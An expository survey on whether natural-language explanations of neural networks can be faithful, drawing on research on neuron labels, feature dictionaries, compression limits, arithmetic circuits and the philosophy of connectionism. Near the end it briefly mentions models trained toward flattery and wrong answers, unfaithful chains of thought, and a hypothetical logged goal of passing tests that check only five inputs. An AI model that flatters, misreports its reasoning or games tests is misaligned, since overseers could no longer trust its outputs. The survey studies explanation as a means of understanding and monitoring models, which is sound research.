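Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores. Their observational test took each explanation to mean that the neuron responds to everything the explanation describes and nothing else. The neurons responded to 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their explanations, and only 50 per cent of the examples they responded to fitted those explanations. The combined score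 was 0.56 out of 1, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

GPT-4's scores did not reflect these errors because each neuron's label was tested on only ten passages, half of them chosen because the neuron was highly active there. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001", ten passages will probably not include the "2001" needed to reveal the mistake.

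In the interventional test, the researchers checked whether the model used neurons as their labels implied. For a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is", they replaced the values of neurons labelled as responding to locations with the values those neurons had for another country. If these neurons carried the country, the model should have named the other country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than choosing the neurons that were most active on the relevant words. Even then, it took hundreds of neurons to have much effect, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

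Huang and colleagues partly blamed the vagueness of natural language. They asked whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and suggested that a programming language might be a better medium. But they had excluded ambiguous examples from the observational test, so vagueness can explain little of the low score. A longer sentence, such as "full stops but not question marks", can also remove this kind of vagueness. The interventional result is stronger evidence that the single neuron was the wrong thing to label.

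### Naming directions instead

The directions in a layer can be easy to describe in words even when its neurons are not. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features remain as separate as before.

To find the directions, researchers train a feature dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network with a list of directions, normally many more than the layer has dimensions. For each activation, it gives each direction a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them, and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training brings the sum close to the original activation while keeping few directions in use. Each direction then gets a label. Other methods start from a chosen concept and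 look for directions that match it, or describe the whole activation in text.

Adler and Shavit cite a dictionary of about twelve million interpretable features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge and is active for text about it in several languages and for pictures of it. The dictionary's makers thought it was probably still orders of magnitude short of complete.

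Dictionaries also fail to reconstruct part of each activation, and researchers call the missing part dark matter. According to Shi and colleagues, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance in a middle layer's activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fell as the dictionaries grew, but the fitted curve levelled off at about 19 per cent. That figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, and other methods might recover more.

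The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is partly systematic. Engels and colleagues could predict some of it from the activation with a simple formula, and large dictionaries mostly failed on the same passages as small ones. When the researchers replaced activations with incomplete reconstructions, the model's predictions got worse. An explanation that uses only a dictionary's labels therefore leaves out something that affects the output.

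The unexplained share of variance is a poor measure of how much an explanation misses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split the activations for various concepts into a small part, closely tied to words the model might produce, and a remainder. The small part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When the researchers exchanged this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainder had this effect in only 5 per cent. A dictionary that misses a twentieth of an activation could therefore lose the main cause of the answer, which a dictionary that misses a fifth might capture.

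A dictionary can also rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Dictionaries of two common designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design found 99.9 per cent of them under similar conditions, so the problem isn't inevitable. But nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so it's hard to tell whether a dictionary has found them.

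Researchers also have to choose how many directions a dictionary contains, and a larger dictionary may split a single feature into several. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in a small language model by dividing up its weights instead of its activations. When they varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. Their division was imperfect, though, because removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts could change the output drastically.

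### Few features at a time

Defenders of verbal explanation can also point out that only a few features are active for any one input. Shi and colleagues describe one set of tests in which dictionaries with about 65,000 directions used between 40 and 200 for each fragment of text. An explanation of one answer therefore needs only a small part of the dictionary.

This also makes interference easier to describe. Words can express interference exactly, as in "feature 1 lowers the reading for feature 2 by half of its own strength." Nobody could write a complete list for twelve million features, which form about 72 trillion pairs, but a hundred active features form only 4,950. Usually it is enough to say that other features caused small disturbances that had little effect, without listing even those pairs.

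An explanation that lists only the active features is unfaithful if interference between them determined the output. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition may contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that cause a network to make a mistake. If it does, a faithful explanation of such a mistake would have to say that many small overlaps between features added up, and someone would have to measure those overlaps to check the explanation.

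The reply also depends on the features being sparse. The calculation for two features sharing a dimension assumed that they occur independently, but a text that mentions a doctor is more likely than most to mention a nurse. Related features are therefore active together more often than by chance, and a dictionary with too few directions tends to merge them. Engels and colleagues also suggested that activations may contain a dense component, which no short list of directions can capture. If so, a sentence that names the active features would omit that component on every input.

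### What labels for directions have shown

Shi and colleagues report that labels for dictionary directions scored higher than labels for neurons when a language model had to predict, from the label alone, when each direction or neuron would be active. But Korznikov and colleagues found that this test is too easy. When they fixed a dictionary's directions at random values and trained only its other parts, the labels for those directions still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary.

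The other parts had still learned from the model's activations, so the random directions were not meaningless. But a good score shows only that a label predicts when a direction is on, not that the network uses that direction. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than ordinary ones in an intervention test, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a few directions to make GPT-2 small produce a different name.

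*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety 2026), a small single-author study, tested the same model on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, whose name the model has to supply. A dictionary contained directions that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer, and removing one of these directions weakened the model's preference for that name. But the model was still correct on 98 per cent of the prompts after fifteen were removed together, and the directions most selective for a name tended to have less effect on the answer.

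The 98 per cent shows that the fifteen directions were not necessary for most of the answers, though the model may have used them and had backups. An explanation that mentioned only these directions would therefore leave out another way the model could get the name. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the directions still came on for the right names, but changing them had much less effect on the answer. So a label that still correctly describes when a direction is on can become misleading about what the direction does.

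## Whether the computation can be compressed into a readable text

A large language model has too many features for anyone to read a full list of them, even if every one were found and correctly labelled, so a readable explanation has to leave out most of the network. Some researchers argue that a text so much shorter than the network cannot be faithful to it, whether or not the network works in parallel or stores its features in superposition.

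### An explanation that would equal the model

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation, she argues, must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and its users can't tell when.

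By an explanation, Rudin means a second, simpler model that copies the first one's predictions. A verbal explanation doesn't have to do that. She mentions that COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes no account of how serious the current crime is. A judge might badly want to know this, although nobody could predict a COMPAS score from it. The statement is incomplete, but leaving things out doesn't make it false. (Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that contain deliberate simplifications, such as a physicist's frictionless plane.)

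Rudin also counts a model as interpretable if a simple explanation matches it exactly. Her argument therefore can't show that a given network has no short, faithful explanation, only that anyone who found an exact one could use it in place of the network. She advises using simple models from the start, which seems right for predicting arrests. Three rules about age and past crimes are about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, but nobody has found a similarly simple replacement for a chatbot.

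An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions without being faithful to the model. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors like age and criminal history, which correlate with race. In that case, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about which factors COMPAS used.

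### A short recipe with a long result

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training the network consists of millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that researchers understand this code well enough to teach it to students. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

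Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a trained neural network may have no compact description because the world it learned from has none. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them to use them. They also compare noughts and crosses with Go. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Playing Go well seems to take so many rules that nobody knows how many, and adding more rules to any short list would still improve a player's game a good deal.

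The evidence for Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism is mostly that nobody had yet found a compact description. In the experiments they cite, researchers could not readily compress photo-classifying networks to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may still find a compact description.

They also set a very high standard, because they want a description from which a programmer could build a working network directly. By that standard, an account of how a telephone operator answers enquiries would have to include the phone book, even though "she looks up the name and reads out the number" faithfully describes what she does. Similarly, a network's store of facts may be incompressible even if the way it uses them is simple. This reply works less well for Go, where the many rules are themselves the method.

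A description can also be short and exact without explaining how a network works. For example, "the weights that this program produces from this data set, starting from this random seed" identifies every weight in the network. Someone with the program and the data could in principle rebuild the network from that description, but it wouldn't help them understand how the network recognises a cat.

### Counting texts and networks

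A 200-word text can hold far less information than the weights of a large network. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 20,000 takes log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits, so 200 words carry at most about 2,860 bits. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to specify. With about 2 to the power of 2,860 possible texts for 2 to the power of 16 billion possible networks, almost none of the networks can have a text of its own. Giving each network its own text would take about 1.1 billion words per text, which is more than eight years of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute.

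But training doesn't choose weights at random. Most strings of a million digits have no short description either, yet "a million sevens" describes one of them exactly, and "the first million digits of π" describes another that looks random. Counting therefore can't show whether a particular trained network has a short description.

The same explanation can also be true of many networks. If someone reorders the neurons in a layer and moves their connections with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10 to the power of 1,100 possible orders, but there are only about 10 to the power of 860 texts of 200 words. That is too few to give each order its own text, though a single sentence can be true of all of them. The counting argument therefore limits how much of a network a reader could rebuild from a text, but not whether the text is true.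 Some researchers now measure how much of a single activation can be rebuilt from a text.

How long an explanation needs to be also depends on what someone wants explained. A complete account of a chatbot would have to include, for example, everything it has learned about balloons, and Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that no readable text could contain such an account. An account of one behaviour, such as adding two numbers below 100, needs to describe only what the network uses for those sums. An account of one output can also leave out everything that didn't affect it. Most people who ask a chatbot for its reasons want only a single answer explained.

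### Trading length for error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned the counting argument into a set of theorems. The paper treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. It measures the length of a function's description by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f. There are 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so at most that many functions can have a description this short. For each k, Rao defines the explanation error as the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve.

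The main theorem is that an explanation g significantly shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, g's program would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

This is an exact form of Rudin's argument, but it rules out less than it may seem to. K(f) can be much smaller than the network, as it would be for a network with a billion weights that only added numbers. No general method can calculate K(f), so the theorem doesn't establish how short an exact explanation of a particular chatbot could be. It also guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the network, which might be on an input that nobody will ever type.

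How quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer matters more. In noughts and crosses, the error reaches zero after three rules, while in Go it seems to fall slowly. It falls even more slowly for a random function. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide the answer to each of 1,024 yes-or-no questions. A text that lists the first 768 answers and guesses "no" for the rest will be wrong on about 128 questions, or one in eight, and only a nearly complete list can bring the error close to zero.

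Rao claims that almost any explanation shorter than the complete list would get at least a quarter of the answers wrong, but the list of 768 is a counterexample. The proof supports the claim only for explanations up to about 18 per cent as long as the complete list. In any case, a useful network is unlikely to behave like a series of coin tosses.

Rao describes a table that can explain any function whose output never changes faster than a fixed rate. The table divides the range of each input number into small intervals and records one output for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals, one input number needs 10 entries, two need 100 and d need 10^d, so the table soon becomes impractically long. This length is enough for every such function, but a particular function may need much less. Rao also states a minimum length for all of them, which can't be right, because a constant function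 meets the condition and "the answer is always 7" describes it exactly.

Explaining a model's behaviour near one input is easier. Rao proves that a local explanation of a given length can always do at least as well as a global one, since it has fewer inputs to cover. The paper also claims that local explanations can be extremely short, but its proof works only where the inputs are so similar that the output hardly changes. There, the explanation can just state the output, as in "For inputs like this one, the answer is about 158," which is accurate but doesn't say how the model got the answer. None of these theorems concerns the model's internal process, so an explanation could satisfy them all and still be as misleading as ProPublica's may have been.

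A different measure of compression does depend on the network's internals. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Running the network on every input would also prove its accuracy, but would require no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should give a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

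Among proofs of the same length, those based on explanations closer to the network's real workings gave stronger guarantees. But the shortest proofs were less faithful because they treated small quantities inside the network as zero. Length therefore involves a tradeoff with faithfulness to the process as well as with error in the output.

### A network that fits in a paragraph

Some trained networks have short descriptions. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those first, and learned to answer nearly all the others only after about 10,000 rounds of training.

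The network places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. It then combines the two inputs using identities that many people learn at school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

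sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

From these it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. One frequency would not separate the answers well. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The network adds up the scores from the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

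This description takes two paragraphs, while the network has roughly 226,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the five cosine waves account for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, but removing everything except the five improved them. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, and accuracy did not change. The description does not meet Rudin's requirement that it equal the network, but what it leaves out seems to contribute nothing useful to the answers.

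The explanation has a gap in the middle, because the identities require multiplication but the neurons only add up their inputs and cut off negative values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that nobody had explained how this layer of neurons produces the right results. They explained it for networks that use the "pizza" algorithm, a variant that Zhong and colleagues had discovered. A pizza network averages the two inputs' points on the circle. The average lies at half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite, so the next layer has to double the angle.

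Yip and colleagues showed that the layer does the doubling by approximating the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. The account also held for another 150 networks, and it let the researchers find an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input. Filling this gap took a separate research project, but the result adds only a few sentences to the explanation.

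A paragraph that is true of one of these networks can be false of another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings lead to different mechanisms, and that some simpler networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. The paper nevertheless proposes one abstract algorithm for all these networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures.

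These networks show that training can produce a computation simple enough to describe in a short text. But each learned a single task with a neat mathematical solution, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks.

### When the explanation is a collection of rules

Language models also learn arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that mattered, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce correct answers for each of the four basic operations. That is about 3,200 neurons per operation, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers.

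Most of these neurons seem to follow simple rules. One becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a feature of one input, such as the first number being even. No single rule picks out 158, but many raise its score slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a general algorithm and memorisation. The two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 look rather like these heuristics.

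"The model uses many heuristics, of these kinds" could be a faithful summary, or it could mean only that nobody has found an explanation. A computer program sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types that the researchers had defined, which is some evidence that the summary is faithful. This would mean little if the types were loose enough to fit almost any neuron, so the results of interventions are better evidence.

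Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that type applied. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The researchers then worked out which types should apply to each of several individual problems. Switching off neurons of those types did far more damage than switching off the same number from other types. The researchers could use the summary to choose these neurons, which they could not have done with an admission of ignorance. The summary is therefore faithful in what it does describe, because it correctly identifies kinds of causes and where they operate.

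The summary is much less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what they had suspected. But the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model was wrong. An explanation of a mistake would therefore have to include how strongly each neuron contributed, which the summary leaves out. Even without that information, describing the 3,200 rules for one operation would take 32,000 words at ten words per neuron. An explanation of a single answer could be much shorter, since it could group the relevant neurons by type and skip the rest.

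The same behaviour may also have a more compact explanation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models, including two of the four that Nikankin and colleagues had used. They found that the models represent a number on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, tracks the last digit. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum, much as the small networks add angles.

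Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by changing the first number in a sum and then restoring only the part of the activation that the helix describes. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, restoring just the helix's nine components had about 86 per cent of the effect of restoring the whole activation. Restoring a standard statistical summary of the same size had about 74 per cent.

The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the result from the helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to model the inputs of individual neurons in terms of helices. "Many heuristics" would then describe the individual neurons, and the helix would describe what they have in common. But the helix did worse than the statistical summary when the models had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, so it probably isn't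 the only way they represent numbers. GPT-J also gets about a fifth of its sums wrong, whereas an exact version of the helix method would get them all right, so the compact account leaves out whatever causes those errors.

The concepts a writer knows therefore partly determine how short a faithful description can be. Someone who looked only for ranges and even numbers would need thousands of rules, but might need only a paragraph after thinking of a helix. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their neuron types by patterns people can recognise. They found no clear pattern in the neurons that fitted none of the types, and some of those neurons may follow rules that are simple only in terms nobody has thought of yet.

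## Whether human concepts fit what the network represents

Kantamneni and Tegmark could briefly describe how a network does addition because people already had the concept of a helix. A network might also represent things people have no concept for. An explanation in existing words, however long, would then misdescribe them or leave them out. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were arguing about this problem decades before large language models existed.

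### Smolensky's hypothesis

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, started from the difference between beginners and experts. A beginner in physics solves a problem by following memorised rules one at a time. An expert often sees the answer without consciously applying any rule. Smolensky called whatever produces the expert's answer the "intuitive processor", and thought it also responsible for perception, fluent speech and practically all skilled behaviour. Most cognitive scientists had assumed that it follows rules too, only unconsciously, and that these rules use the same concepts that people consciously apply to the task. Smolensky proposed a different hypothesis, in three parts:

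1. The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Equations containing the connection weights determine how the state changes.
2. The things in it that correspond to conscious concepts are complex patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
3. Complete, formal and precise descriptions of it are generally tractable only at the level of the units, not at the level of concepts.

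Smolensky wrote that the intuitive processor "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description". He thought that people could describe such a system in ordinary concepts, but that the description would leave something out, stay qualitative or hold only approximately. He compared such a description to Newtonian mechanics, which approximates quantum mechanics well under some conditions and badly under others.

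One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistor increases. Some of its units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Many of these combinations reflect Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, but no single unit contains the law.

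If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the right answer. It even settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a program that applies rules one by one. Under these conditions, "It applies Ohm's law" is an excellent description. But someone who had read only that description would not expect what the network does when the question contains contradictory information. It satisfies as many of its constraints as it can, even if it has to break Ohm's law.

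Another network learned which of 40 features, such as a ceiling or a toilet, go together in rooms that people had described. Given a ceiling and an oven as input, it adds a coffee cup but no fireplace. It has no unit for kitchens or bathrooms. A typical bathroom is just a combination of features that fits the network's weights better than similar combinations, such as the same room without a bathtub. Smolensky thought it useful to say that the network has a concept of a bathroom, but conceded that one might call such descriptions "merely metaphorical".

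Smolensky formulated his hypothesis without trying to show that it was true. The first two parts fit most artificial neural networks reasonably well, so the third is in dispute. His reason for it is that patterns interact in complicated ways even though units interact simply. Suppose a unit becomes active only if its total input exceeds 1, and two patterns each give it 0.7. Neither pattern activates the unit alone, but together they do, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In a network without thresholds, where every unit just adds up its weighted inputs, patterns follow exact laws of the same kind as units do, but such networks can't do very much.

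A network's pattern for a concept also varies with context. To find its pattern for coffee, one might subtract its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The result would include features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee or a man with coffee would each give a different pattern. Smolensky held that these patterns are alike enough to have similar effects but aren't identical. An explanation that used the word "coffee" for all of them would be slightly inaccurate each time.

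These points don't rule out describing the network in words. By the conceptual level, Smolensky meant the concepts that people consciously use for a task, and English can express many others. His own example of a feature below that level, from a network that forms the past tense of verbs, is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Few people think about their mouths this way when they form a past tense, but phoneticians have words for it. Similarly, people don't add hours on a clock by multiplying cosines, but Nanda and colleagues could explain in English that their network does. Smolensky wanted the science of language to consist, as far as possible, of laws stated in words, even if a speaker's knowledge of language consists of connection strengths.

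### A network without separate beliefs

People usually explain what someone did by citing particular beliefs and desires. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that explanations of this kind cannot be true of certain networks:

1. Everyday explanation assumes that beliefs are separate from each other, have meanings, and cause actions and further beliefs.
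2. In some networks, all the stored propositions share the same weights and units.
3. Whenever such a network gives an answer, many of these weights and units contribute to it, so there is no fact about which stored proposition caused the answer.
4. Nothing in such a network is therefore a belief in the everyday sense.

To illustrate the first premise, they imagine Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler claim to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. He concludes the butler is lying. Either piece of knowledge would have been enough, but people assume there is a fact about which one he actually used, or whether he used both.

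Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human minds work like these networks, people have no beliefs. They did not argue that minds do work this way. The argument does not need this assumption when it is applied to an artificial network, because researchers can examine how the network stores information.

The researchers' own example, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It judges whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" are true. Eight digits encode the animal and eight encode what it has. For example, dogs are 11000011 and fur is 00001111. The researchers trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not identify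 any part of Network B as its memory that fish have eggs.

That seems right, but it is not clear that Network A stores sixteen separate facts. A single rule gives all sixteen answers: dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, while fish have scales, fins and gills. The rule also gives the right answers for two sentences outside the training set. Network A accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales".

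The network's hidden units must combine information about the animal and the body part, perhaps by sorting both animals and body parts into two groups. Adding up separate evidence from each would not be enough. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, while "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false, but both pairs contain the same animals and body parts, so adding would give them the same total.

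Ramsey and colleagues did not test whether Network A does this. If it does, it would be true to say that the network accepted the sentence because fleas go with the group that dogs belong to, and false to say that it remembered that dogs have fleas. So showing that a network has no separate beliefs rules out only explanations that cite such beliefs.

### Whether shared weights make every memory active

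The third premise has attracted the most criticism. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took the premise to rest on the idea that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too. They presented a model as a counterexample and concluded that everyday psychology and connectionism complement each other.

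A network with two weights shows how such a counterexample is possible. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. One memory contributes 3 to both weights, and another contributes 1 to the first weight and −1 to the second, so the weights are 4 and 2. If both inputs are 1, the output is 4 + 2 = 6. Deleting the second memory changes both weights to 3, but the output is still 6. The deletion does change the output for other inputs, such as 1 and −1, where the output is 2 with the memory and 0 without it.

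This example may not apply to trained networks. Its two memories don't interfere because their input patterns are at right angles, whereas in Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units and share six of them. Network A's hidden units also do more than add their inputs. A defender of the argument can say that whatever is causally separate in a model like Forster and Saidel's isn't truly distributed. But the example shows that shared storage alone does not make every memory active, so the third premise needs evidence about the particular network.

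The philosopher Andy Clark replied that a network whose individual weights look like a tangle can still have a meaningful description at a higher level. For example, researchers used statistical methods to group the activations of NETtalk's hidden units and found patterns for vowels and consonants. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered identifying beliefs with patterns of this kind, but objected that the patterns don't last. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while asleep, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

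The objection works against treating an activation pattern as a stored belief. It matters much less for explaining a single answer, because only what was active at the time could have caused it. Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for the California ones and showed which features mattered, even though these are distributed over many units. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone found a hidden way in which such networks encode propositions separately, but they thought their critics had to show that this was likely. Features like those for Texas provide some evidence for such an encoding, although they represent a US state and not a proposition such as "Dallas is in Texas".

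Ramsey and colleagues had also claimed that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. Smolensky argued in 1995 that they do, and that connectionist psychology can accommodate beliefs. The simplest case shows what they might share. If a network outputs "true" whenever its weighted inputs add up to more than zero, then all the networks that output "true" for inputs of 1 and 1 have weights whose sum is positive, whatever else they have learned. But this shared property hardly does more than restate that they output "true" for those inputs, and it doesn't show that any of them has a separate memory that causes the answer.

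### Words for what only machines notice

Smolensky's phonetic feature had a name because linguists had already studied speech, but nobody has studied most of what a language model learns. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines have different concepts. They argue that people therefore need new words that are general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. People would use some of these words to teach machines concepts they care about, and others to learn concepts that machines have.

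Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word or word fragment it can read as a list of numbers. The researchers add a list for the new word and adjust only those numbers, using examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. The rest of the model stays the same, so the word has to use something the model can already do. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made answers more varied. These show that the method works, but people already had both concepts.

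A later paper by Hewitt and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), comes closer to explanation. The researchers trained new words for behaviours such as flattery and giving wrong answers, then asked the model what the words meant. They tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it produced the same behaviour, which is a much better check than asking whether the definition sounds sensible. But some of the ordinary words that passed, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, seemed to people unrelated to the behaviour. A description can evidently give a model the right information and still mislead a person, so testing it only on a model cannot show that people would understand it correctly.

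### Chess concepts taught by example

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts by searching AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the continuations it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if the direction fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

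The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally chose moves in new positions. All four did better in the final round than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

The study had only four players, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or chance. Players may also have chosen the same moves as AlphaZero for other good reasons, without learning the same concepts. The study is still some evidence that people can learn from a representation they have no word for. It is less evidence that anyone can put these concepts into words, because the lessons consisted of positions and moves, not verbal definitions.

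A grandmaster who had learned one of these concepts could name it, and an explanation using that name would be in natural language in the same sense as any technical explanation. When chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, they explained burning with the recently coined word "oxygen", but they were still writing in French or English. A new word seems to count as natural language if people can learn to apply it to fresh cases and combine it with words they already have. A chess term that players could recognise in new positions would meet this test, but a list of numbers to which only a language model responds would not, even if it looked like a word on the screen.

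New words make an explanation less useful to most readers. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot refused a loan application would have to learn the words first, and perhaps study many examples. An explanation full of new words might therefore be faithful to the network but explain nothing to the person who asked.

### From concepts to propositions

Even a vocabulary that named every feature correctly would not be enough for an explanation. If the features for "bridge" and "red" are both active, the network may represent that the bridge is red or that a red car is on a bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to identify which propositions a system represents and its attitude to each, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or considering it 70 per cent likely. People explain one another in these terms,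 and Chalmers expects them to be central to explaining AI too.

His main challenge to researchers is thought logging, his term for building a program that records a system's relevant attitudes as they change. An entry might be "goal: pass the tests; belief: the tests check only five inputs". A user would learn far more from an accurate log of this kind than from a list of active features.

Chalmers admits that existing methods fall well short of this. Feature dictionaries find concepts, not propositions. A probe, a small program trained to detect particular information in activations, finds only what its designers thought to look for. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but it may be unfaithful. The log would also have to be selective, since anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Whether AI systems have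 beliefs and desires is controversial, so the log might have to record states that only resemble them in some respects.

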